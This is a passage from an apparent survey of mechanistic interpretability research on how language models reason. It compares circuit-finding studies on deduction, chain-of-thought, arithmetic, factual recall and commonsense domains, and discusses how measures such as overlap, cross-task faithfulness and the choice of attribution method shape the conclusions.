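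Qu and Gomes identified 297 heads in layers 23–36 that attend to the irrelevant sentence and directly raise or lower the logit of a token that begins to use it. Setting all 297 to zero reduced accuracy to 2% on ordinary problems that the model had solved, while removing the same number of random heads reduced it only to 98%. Two annotators, who did not know which heads had been removed, examined 60 failures from each condition. Wrong or missing operations were involved in 91% of the failures when the selected heads were removed, compared with 10% when random heads were removed.

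However, the 297 heads are about a third of all the heads in those layers, and the random heads came from other layers. The experiment shows that planning depends on this part of the model, but not that these heads matter more than their neighbours. The heads' direct effects on the token also did not reliably predict their overall role. Doubling the output of the heads that oppose the distraction corrected 51% of the distracted answers, but doubling that of the heads that favour it also corrected 33%, compared with 19% for random heads.

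### Deduction one decision at a time

When a model writes out a chain of deductions, researchers can study each step separately. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses puzzles whose facts are letters. If A, F and K are known, one rule might derive D from A, and another might derive E from F and K. The prompt includes worked examples, and the model writes down the facts it uses, the rule it applies and the conclusion.

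The models were confident about most tokens in these solutions, such as the punctuation and the derived fact. They were least certain at three decisions, so the researchers designed corrupted prompts that each change the right choice at one of them:

| Decision | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Which fact to use (premise selection) | Replace a fact that the step uses |
| Whether to stop adding facts | Change the rules so that the chosen fact now needs a second one |
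| Which rule to apply | Move the right rule's content to another rule number, or change the chosen fact |

Suppose Rule 4 derives D from A. If the corrupted prompt numbers the same rule 7, the correct token changes from "4" to "7", while the facts and the conclusion stay the same. The researchers patched each head just before the decision and ranked the heads by how much of the clean logit difference patching each one restored.

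In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers kept the top 30 heads for each decision, about 3% of the model's 1,024, and they kept the same proportion in four other models. Patching these heads at the same time restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules, and roughly 60–85% for stopping. The results were similar on new puzzles and in two formats closer to ordinary language. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers. Patching the top 30 of those usually restored much less, probably because many heads carry the same information.

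The sets of heads used for the three decisions overlap, so a model can use some of the same heads for different steps of a deduction. In Llama, head 24 in layer 17 helps to choose both facts and rules, and heads 1 and 2 in layer 10 read both the rules and the chosen fact.

Zeroing about 3% of the heads, chosen from the top-ranked ones for all three decisions, reduced the accuracy of reasoning steps to almost zero in every model. Zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers did far less damage. Without the chosen heads, the models still wrote in the right format, but their deductions were wrong. Scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, also fell, though less. In one failure, the model could no longer read the information in the problem, so some of these heads may retrieve information from prompts in general. Zero ablation itself may also have caused some of the damage.

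### What written reasoning changes

Once a model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" is part of its input. The early layers can then process it like any other subject, so the model can recall the capital as it would any other fact, and the second fact no longer comes too late. Written arithmetic works the same way. After writing 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, the model only has to multiply 9 by the price. In four models that Cheng and colleagues tested, written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 59 percentage points on calculating a given expression, but by only 7 on formulating a problem with letters instead of numbers.

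Writing out the steps also makes circuits harder to find. Activation patching and attribution graphs explain the prediction of a single token, while a long solution may have thousands. If the model has already written "so the total is 18", a circuit for the final "18" may consist of heads that copy the earlier one. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by supplying the correct reasoning up to each decision, but that does not show how one decision affects later ones.

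In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) collected attention-head activations throughout a solution written by Qwen2.5-0.5B, then patched them into a run where the same model was about to answer directly. Patching single heads made no meaningful difference. Patching sets of heads moved the output towards the one that followed written reasoning, and did so to a lesser extent even when the activations came from a different problem. Random activations did not have this effect.

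For long solutions, a sentence may be a better unit of analysis than a token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems by DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations with it and 100 without it, and compared the final answers. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than calculations did. Many calculations follow from an earlier plan, so the model tends to produce them again even if it rewrites that part.

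The same study found "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, usually plans, doubts and checks. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do so on the other half (correlation 0.67). Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But the attention a sentence received from these heads was only weakly related to its measured influence on later sentences (average rank correlation 0.22).

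Some of the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Ending the reasoning there shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The reasoning before that point can strongly affect the answer, and *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that small changes to activations in the reasoning can reverse the final answer. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) identified features inside the model that are active just before it writes "wait" and influence whether it then starts again, recalls something or checks its work.

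### Heads that appear when models learn to reason

Training a model to reason at length changes which heads are important, but whether it creates specialised reasoning heads is less clear. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to compare circuits before and after such training. Training on worked solutions added many new heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. Training by trial and error, with a reward for right answers, added fewer heads, and heads were added and removed as the reward rose and fell.

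Park and colleagues then set 5–10 heads at a time to zero in two distilled models, which were trained on a larger model's solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. "New heads" appeared with the training, and "recall heads" come from circuits for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

| Model and test | No heads removed | New heads removed | Recall heads removed |
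|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 0 |
| 1.5B, AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 0 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| 7B, AMC | 81.9 | 78.3 | 79.5 |

Removing the new heads hurt the smaller model, but much less than removing the recall heads did. In the larger model, removing the new heads improved both AIME scores. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the first drop in the table represents one problem and the gain from 40.0 to 53.3 represents four.

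The choice of prompts may explain why the new heads matter so little. Park and colleagues found the circuits by contrasting typical openings from the two models, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the". Some of the selected heads may therefore control the style of the opening and have little to do with solving the problem.

Users can turn Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on or off, which allows a comparison within one model. It solved 80% of the AIME 2024 problems with reasoning on and 30% with it off. Yet Park and colleagues found no heads that were important only when reasoning was on. The circuits for the two modes largely overlapped, and the model used more heads when it had to answer without reasoning first.

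## Do different reasoning types use different parts of a model?

Different reasoning types use different parts of a model to some extent. In the largest direct comparison, formal, physical and social reasoning relied on mostly different neurons, though tasks of different types still shared more neurons than expected by chance. There is less evidence on arithmetic and factual recall, and none of the main circuit comparisons covers arithmetic, facts and common sense together. The answer also depends on how researchers measure the similarity of two circuits.

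### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

The simplest measure is overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU) or the Jaccard index. It divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number of parts in either. Suppose that the circuits for sums and for capital cities have 100 parts each and share 20. Each circuit then has 80 parts of its own, so there are 180 different parts in total:

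overlap = 20 / (80 + 80 + 20) = 20 / 180 ≈ 0.11

An overlap of 0.11 therefore means that the circuits share a fifth of their parts. Some researchers report this share as 20%, which makes the same result look almost twice as large.

Whether 0.11 is high depends on the size of the circuits. The expected overlap would be about 0.0005 if each circuit were a random 0.1% of the model's parts, and about 0.14 if each were a random 25%. Unequal sizes also limit the overlap, so a circuit of 100 parts that lies entirely inside one of 400 has an overlap of only 0.25.

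Overlap counts every part equally, although a few parts often have most of the effect on the output. Cross-task faithfulness takes importance into account by testing whether one task's circuit can perform another task. To test the capital-city circuit on sums, researchers calculate faithfulness on sums as usual, but keep the parts in the capital-city circuit instead of those in the sums circuit. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 for the corrupted run and 0 with the capital-city circuit, faithfulness is (0 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.2.

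Overlap and cross-task faithfulness can disagree. Two circuits that share only 20 of their 100 parts may do each other's tasks well if those 20 matter most, while two that share 90 may fail if one lacks the attention head that brings over the second number. Cross-task faithfulness can also differ by direction, since a large circuit may perform a small circuit's task but not the reverse. Hanna and colleagues consider it valuable for comparing circuits, but warn that a circuit from another task can score well only because it leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

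### Sums, copied numbers and facts

Stolfo and colleagues made an early comparison in GPT-J. They had found that late MLP blocks at the last token supply the result of a sum, and they tested whether those blocks also supply the answers to other questions. One task was to copy a number from the prompt, which requires no calculation. For example, if Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens, how many pens does he have? The other task was to complete a fact, and its prompts came in pairs that differed only in the subject.

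For each task, the researchers patched every MLP block at every token position and added up the effects on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the share of this total that came from MLP blocks at the last token in the second half of the model.

| Task | Share from late MLP blocks (%) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 40.2 |
| Arithmetic in number words | 27.8 |
| Arithmetic in digits, where both prompts have the same answer | 4.4 |
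| Copying a number | 8.7 |
| Facts | 4.2 |

The third row uses pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The share falls sharply there because the late blocks mostly carry the result, which is 32 in both cases. The low figure for copying shows that a numeric answer alone does not make the late blocks important. For facts, the main effect was in early MLP blocks at the subject, which matches the usual account of factual recall.

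Stolfo and colleagues then studied the 4,096 numbers in the output vector of the layer 19 MLP block. They call these numbers neurons, although each mixes contributions from many neurons. For each task, they patched the numbers one at a time and listed the 400 with the largest effects. The lists for arithmetic in digits and in words shared 50% of their entries. Each arithmetic list shared 22–23% with the list for copying and 9–10% with the list for facts. Two random lists would share 9.8%.

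The comparison with copying is more informative than the one with facts, because arithmetic and copying both had answers from 1 to 20. Late blocks contribute little to factual recall, so many of the top 400 units for facts in layer 19 may hardly matter. If so, that list would overlap with any other about as often as chance predicts. The early blocks process both the numbers in a sum and the subject of a fact, but the study did not compare individual units there.

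### Language against reasoning and knowledge

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain handles the form of language separately from reasoning and knowledge. To test whether language models do the same, Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits for ten tasks. Five tasks concerned language itself, such as matching a verb to its subject or forming the plural of an invented word. The other five, which the researchers call functional, were identifying indirect objects, tracking what is in a box, recalling the colour of an object described in the prompt, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming a country's capital.

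Researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 for each task in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average circuit size ranged from 0.71% of the model's edges for verb agreement to 3.00% for object colours.

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two language tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
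| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The median overlap across all pairs was 0.11, and the overlaps don't clearly separate the language tasks from the others. Cross-task faithfulness does separate them clearly. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five language tasks fell into one group. The capital-city task and its reverse, naming the country for a given capital, formed a separate group from both the language tasks and the other functional tasks.

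However, this is poor evidence for a common reasoning mechanism. A median of 0.14 means the circuit for one functional task typically recovers only about a seventh of the model's performance on another. The largest overlap, 0.43, was between the two capital-city tasks, which use the same facts in opposite directions. The three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

In Llama-3 8B, Hanna and colleagues also found a circuit for arithmetic such as "25 + 3 =". It did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for any other task, including choosing a later year, even though both tasks involve numbers and would count as formal reasoning.

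The components shared by the circuits were mostly MLP blocks. Every circuit contained every MLP block in its model, so comparing whole MLP blocks cannot distinguish these tasks. Most of the edges that appeared in all circuits also ran from one MLP block to another. The overlap between circuits was low with or without these common edges. Excluding them cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

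### The same sum in digits and in words

A circuit that seems to do arithmetic might only read and write digits. Kisako and colleagues tested this in five models of roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters by varying the format and the task separately. The models calculated expressions such as 2 * 12 + 3, calculated the same expressions in words, and wrote the expressions out in words without calculating them. Kisako and colleagues compared these tasks with others, such as grammar and vocabulary. The table shows cross-task faithfulness in Qwen3-8B for circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges.

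| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out the sum | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing out the sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit for sums written in words performed sums written in digits as well as the digit circuit did, and the two circuits had a relatively high overlap. This is consistent with the findings that the two formats shared 50% of their top units in GPT-J, and that some neurons were common to symbols, code and word problems (Naganna and colleagues).

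Circuits for arithmetic and grammar overlapped less symmetrically. The circuits for sums were useless for verb agreement, but in Qwen3-8B the circuit for verb agreement recovered 0.24 of the model's performance on sums in digits, 40% of what the sums' own circuit recovered. The circuits for choosing "he" or "she" and for naming a category, such as "flower" for roses, scored 0.23 and 0.29 on sums. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for those three tasks scored only 0.02 to 0.09 on sums, compared with 0.41 for the sums' own circuit. Testing random circuits of the same size would help to show whether the Qwen3-8B scores reflect a shared mechanism or what almost any large set of edges can recover.

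Writing out a sum raises a similar problem. It requires no calculation, but its circuit recovered 0.48 on sums in digits, four-fifths as much as the circuit for those sums. Kisako and colleagues suspect that fixing the circuit's size at 2.5% adds edges that writing out the sum doesn't need. When they kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.85, the circuit performed worse on other tasks, and arithmetic and language separated more clearly.

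They also tested whether the circuit a model uses to parse arithmetic expressions works on sentences, and vice versa. In 6 + 2 * 5, the multiplication comes first, much as some words in a sentence group together before they combine with the rest. In one task, the model had to identify the first term to calculate. In the other, it had to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, the expression circuit scored 0.14 on sentences and the sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions, while each scored well above 0.5 on its own task.

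The circuit for parsing expressions also scored only 0.24 on sums, even though a person has to find the first term before calculating. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not work out the order of operations before solving sums. The models might instead compute several terms at once, perhaps with a bag of heuristics like the one Nikankin and colleagues describe.

### Formal, physical and social reasoning

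The comparisons above mostly set arithmetic against language. Han and colleagues (August 2026) also compared different kinds of reasoning, in six much larger models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks fall into four domains:

- Language: eight tasks on grammar, word forms and word meanings.
- Formal reasoning: nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks on code and simple algorithms.
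- Physical reasoning: nine tasks, such as whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning: nine tasks, such as how someone feels after winning or losing a competition.

The four domains are based on networks identified in the human brain, although the researchers note that many of the individual tasks have no brain measurements. Physical and social reasoning cover much of what people call common sense, but factual recall is not one of the domains.

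For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to score every neuron at the last token before the answer. They kept the 0.1% of neurons that did most to support the right answer, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, and dropped a task for any model that got both right in fewer than 60% of the task's pairs.

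Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. This means that tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains shared about 6%. Even the 3.0% overlap is about 60 times what two random sets of this size would have. Part of that excess is unsurprising, since the important neurons for all the domains are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers.

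In each of the six models, tasks overlapped more within domains (11.1–14.2%) than across them (2.3–3.5%). An algorithm also sorted the tasks into four groups using only their overlaps. Its groups scored 0.78 for agreement with the four domains, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

To test whether the neurons affect the answers, Han and colleagues changed the top neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, they might run the model on a question about melting and freezing but set the top neurons for floating and sinking to the values they have on the corrupted version of that question. The rest of the model ran as usual. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The researchers never tested a task on its own neurons, which would have inflated the same-domain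 average.

The results differ considerably between domains. All figures in the next table are percentages or percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
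| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average drop of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight would lower the average to 19.1 points. Formal reasoning also includes several closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers in symbols, adding two in words, and adding three. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Changing the neurons for a social task harmed other social tasks more than tasks in other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

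In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they set the top language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they zeroed the top physical-reasoning neurons instead, its answer was fluent but physically wrong. They zeroed the top 5% of neurons here, rather than the top 0.1%, so that the effects would be visible in a single answer.

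### Shared wording and other explanations

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording. Physical questions mention objects and materials, and social questions mention people and feelings, so the overlaps might reflect subject matter instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar the prompts were, using the prompts' vocabulary, two kinds of word vectors, and a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences. Sorting the tasks by these measures recovered the four domains much less well than sorting them by neurons, which scored 0.78. The best of the measures, the sentence model, scored 0.39.

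Using a regression, they also found that two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This held for every measure of similarity, but the coefficient for belonging to the same domain was 0.38 to 0.47 with three of the measures and only 0.14 with the sentence model. Similarity in meaning therefore seems to account for a good part of the pattern, though not all of it.

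These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. At the last token, many important neurons directly promote the answer, and most arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. Some of the overlap within formal reasoning may therefore come from neurons that help write numbers. This is less of a concern for physical reasoning, where the answers are "floats" and "sinks" in one task and "melt" and "freeze" in another.

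A second check used the smallest GPT-2, which can handle the language tasks but not the others. It gave the right answer to both versions of a prompt 77% of the time on language, 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning. The reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still had 2.67 times the overlap of tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57, and the remaining difference was small and only borderline significant.

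GPT-2 doesn't show the separation, which suggests that the prompts alone don't cause it. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, age and training, and it mostly fails to detect the detail that changes the answer. Its result therefore doesn't show whether the separation in the larger models comes from how they reason or from their more detailed representation of the subject matter.

The separation is also clearest among the strongest neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but random sets of that size would overlap by only about 2.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing the top 5% reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them, so the wider set of neurons contributes to several domains.

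How much accuracy drops depends on how the researchers changed the neurons. Replacing a neuron's value with its value from the corrupted prompt adds evidence for the wrong answer, while replacing it with an average value or zero only removes evidence for the right one. The table shows Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Value from the corrupted prompt | Average value | Zero |
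|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With all three methods, drops were larger within a domain than across domains. But the smaller within-domain drops show that the model can answer most physical and social questions without the top neurons from another task in the same domain, even though those neurons can push it towards the wrong answer. Li and Subramani tested circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, and found weaker evidence that these can be separated by task.

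Han and colleagues propose that models separate the domains to keep different computations from interfering with each other, both while the model runs and while it learns, but they don't test this explanation. In brains, separation might also save energy by keeping most neurons quiet, but training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons.

The search also leaves out attention heads and every position before the last token. In GPT-type models, much of factual recall happens in early MLP blocks at the subject's tokens. If the same search were extended to a factual question such as the capital of France, it would find the neurons that help to produce "Paris" but miss those that add information about France.

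### Recall against reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) addresses the missing comparison more directly, but with only 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. A typical recall question asks for the capital of France. The reasoning questions include puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which the model has to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences.

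The researchers selected layers, heads and neurons whose activity differed between the recall and reasoning sets, then disabled them. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered both by 2%.

With 30 questions per set, a drop of 15 percentage points amounts to four or five questions, and a drop of 2 points to less than one. The selection of heads is also a concern. About 74% of the model's heads differed significantly between the two sets, as one would expect if the prompts simply looked different, and translation puzzles do look very different from a question about France.

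The conclusions also go beyond the reported results. The abstract reports a consistent pattern across Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models, but the experimental set-up uses only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the paper lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The paper places recall in early and middle layers and reasoning in deeper ones, yet the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25. The experiment at most justifies repeating the comparison with more questions and better-matched prompts.

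Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, removed the parts of a model's weights that seem to store memorised text, then tested which other abilities got worse. The parts they removed are directions in the weights of the MLP blocks, and each direction can involve many neurons.

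The method relies on curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error, or loss, rises when the weights change in a given direction. Average curvature is high for directions that the model uses for many texts, because they have a steady effect on the loss across all of those texts. It is low for a direction that helps to recite one passage, because that direction may matter a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for anything else.

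To estimate the curvature, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2 7B. For each weight matrix W, they calculated which input directions vⱼ are most active and which output directions uᵢ the loss is most sensitive to. With μⱼ and λᵢ for those two strengths, they wrote the matrix as a sum and scored each term:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with curvature λᵢ × μⱼ for each term

They kept the terms with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this only in layers 23 to 25, which they chose because editing them suppressed memorised text well. After the edit, the model recited 3.4% of memorised training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. The next table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on each kind of task.

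| Kind of task | Performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The edited model also lost little accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so this is a rare case of one intervention affecting arithmetic, facts and common sense differently. On one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model up to the final step, 20 + 80 + 160, where the original answered 260 and the edited model answered 220. On a harder benchmark, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science.

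After the edit, accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78%. A direction that the model uses for many common facts would have a higher average curvature, so the edit would be less likely to remove it.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions that few other texts use. The second explanation is compatible with both the heuristics and the helix. The researchers found that simple sums activated the low-curvature directions unusually strongly, which supports their account of the damage but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

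The result also doesn't show that arithmetic and factual recall use the same parts of the model. The edit removed thousands of little-used directions, so it would have damaged both abilities even if they depended on different directions. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and this loss of precision may affect tasks with a single exact answer first. A more direct test would be to remove only the directions active during arithmetic, then measure factual recall and commonsense reasoning.

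## How much do the results depend on the unit and the method?

Whether two tasks use different parts of a model depends heavily on what counts as a part. Li and Subramani compared the same tasks in the same models using circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, then circuits of single neurons, and got nearly opposite results. The heads and blocks in a circuit were mostly the same from one example to another, whether the examples came from the same task or different tasks, while the neurons differed in both cases.

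### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), identifying indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about a colour stated in the prompt (CopyColors), and the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions. They used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and 200 others to test them.

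The study first built a separate circuit for each example from the 10% of components or neurons with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. The study measured consistency by reuse, the share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. If the circuit for "47 + 63 =" has 70 components, and 63 of them are in the addition circuit, reuse for that example is 63/70, or 90%. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the model, almost no part would appear in half of them, and reuse would be close to zero.

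The measure of specificity compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from other circuits:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other five tasks' circuits

Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 percentage points, and ablating each of the other circuits lowers it by 50 points on average. The gap is then 30 points. Li and Subramani also measured necessity. They subtracted the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size from the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, then divided the result by the model's original accuracy.

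| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse (%) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

### Why component circuits look alike

Much of the similarity between component circuits comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and a circuit of the top 10% has 24 components. EAP-IG selects mostly MLP blocks, with an average of 23.7 of the 24 components for addition and 20 for the hard science questions. Any two circuits made up of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks would share at least 22, so their overlap would be at least 22/26, or 0.85, whatever the tasks. In the two Gemma models, the overlap between tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00.

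Ablating such a circuit removes most of the model's MLP blocks, which would ruin almost any task, so the gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence that models add and answer science questions in the same way. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, which is three MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

The necessity scores for components have a related problem. The random set should contain as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random set. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

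In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose function Li and Subramani did not examine, and three are heads. At the last token, head 10 in layer 4 puts 76% of its attention on the opening marker, so it is an attention sink. Head 18 in layer 15 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. Much of that goes to the words that matter for the task, with 34% on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the indirect-object task. Head 21 in layer 9 splits its attention between the opening marker and the body, and favours the option letters in multiple-choice questions. The last two look like general-purpose heads for collecting relevant words, though attention weights on 16 prompts per task don't show what they copy.

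The circuits lack specificity except on addition. Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one task, this time using only components that appear in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on five tasks, but ablating the exclusive parts did the most on addition, removing 95% of the model's accuracy there but an average of 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the exclusive parts must include several MLP blocks, because addition uses all 28 while an average example of any other task uses 17 to 22. This agrees with Stolfo and colleagues' finding that late MLP blocks contribute far more to sums than to copied numbers or facts.

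### Why neuron circuits vary between examples

Li and Subramani take low reuse as a sign that a task's circuit may be too noisy to describe the task. Some of the variation between examples is probably noise in their individual scores, but some should remain even with perfect scores, because the examples differ in content.

For example, in Li and Subramani's tests on indirect objects, ablating the neurons that recur across examples left the models' accuracy unchanged. They then ran a similar test on Gemma 2 2B with features instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of features for each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change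 with the example.

The bag of heuristics would produce the same pattern in arithmetic. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 helps with 226 − 68 = 158 but not with 27 + 35 = 62. A model that adds using many such neurons will have low reuse even if it always adds correctly. Low reuse is therefore evidence against a small, fixed set of neurons that solves every example, but it is compatible with a larger set in which different examples use different neurons.

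The few neurons that recur still matter for most tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit has 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Ablating it lowered accuracy more than ablating random neurons did, and the difference was 57% of the original accuracy.

Reuse can be high even when a model cannot do the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a small model with public training checkpoints, through about four trillion tokens of training. They measured the share of each example's component circuit that recurred in at least 95% of examples. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67%, when accuracy was still near chance on most of the tasks (addition, the science questions and CopyColors). It then declined.

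### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often rank components differently. The average rank correlation between their component scores was 0.36. Component circuits also differed more between methods than between tasks, as measured by their overlap. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

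EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which raises the second figure and partly explains the comparison. Among neurons, the task matters at least as much as the method. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, while the average overlap between circuits for different tasks was at most 0.12 in every model. The overlap between the methods was highest for addition, at 0.32 to 0.43.

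The choice of method can determine whether a task appears to depend mainly on MLP blocks or on attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for identifying indirect objects is 95% MLP blocks, while the RelP circuit is 81% attention heads. RelP also selects components from later layers than EAP-IG does, so conclusions about where in the model a task happens can be just as sensitive to the method.

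It is hard to say which method is more accurate. Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on the MIB benchmark, where EAP-IG had originally ranked first. In Li and Subramani's tests, ablating EAP-IG's component circuits did much more damage, relative to ablating random sets, than ablating RelP's did, but EAP-IG's circuits also contain more MLP blocks. The two methods' neuron circuits did about equally well. Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradients on the corrupted prompt, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of the corrupted and clean prompts, so even accurate scores could differ if the model has backup parts.

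Scoring a finished circuit adds further uncertainty. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 finding by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders that the standard metrics for evaluating circuits can be fragile. The type of ablation mattered little here, though. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros produced accuracy losses that correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for components and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. The specificity gap for neurons grew to 36.1 points with EAP-IG.

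### How other studies find clear modules

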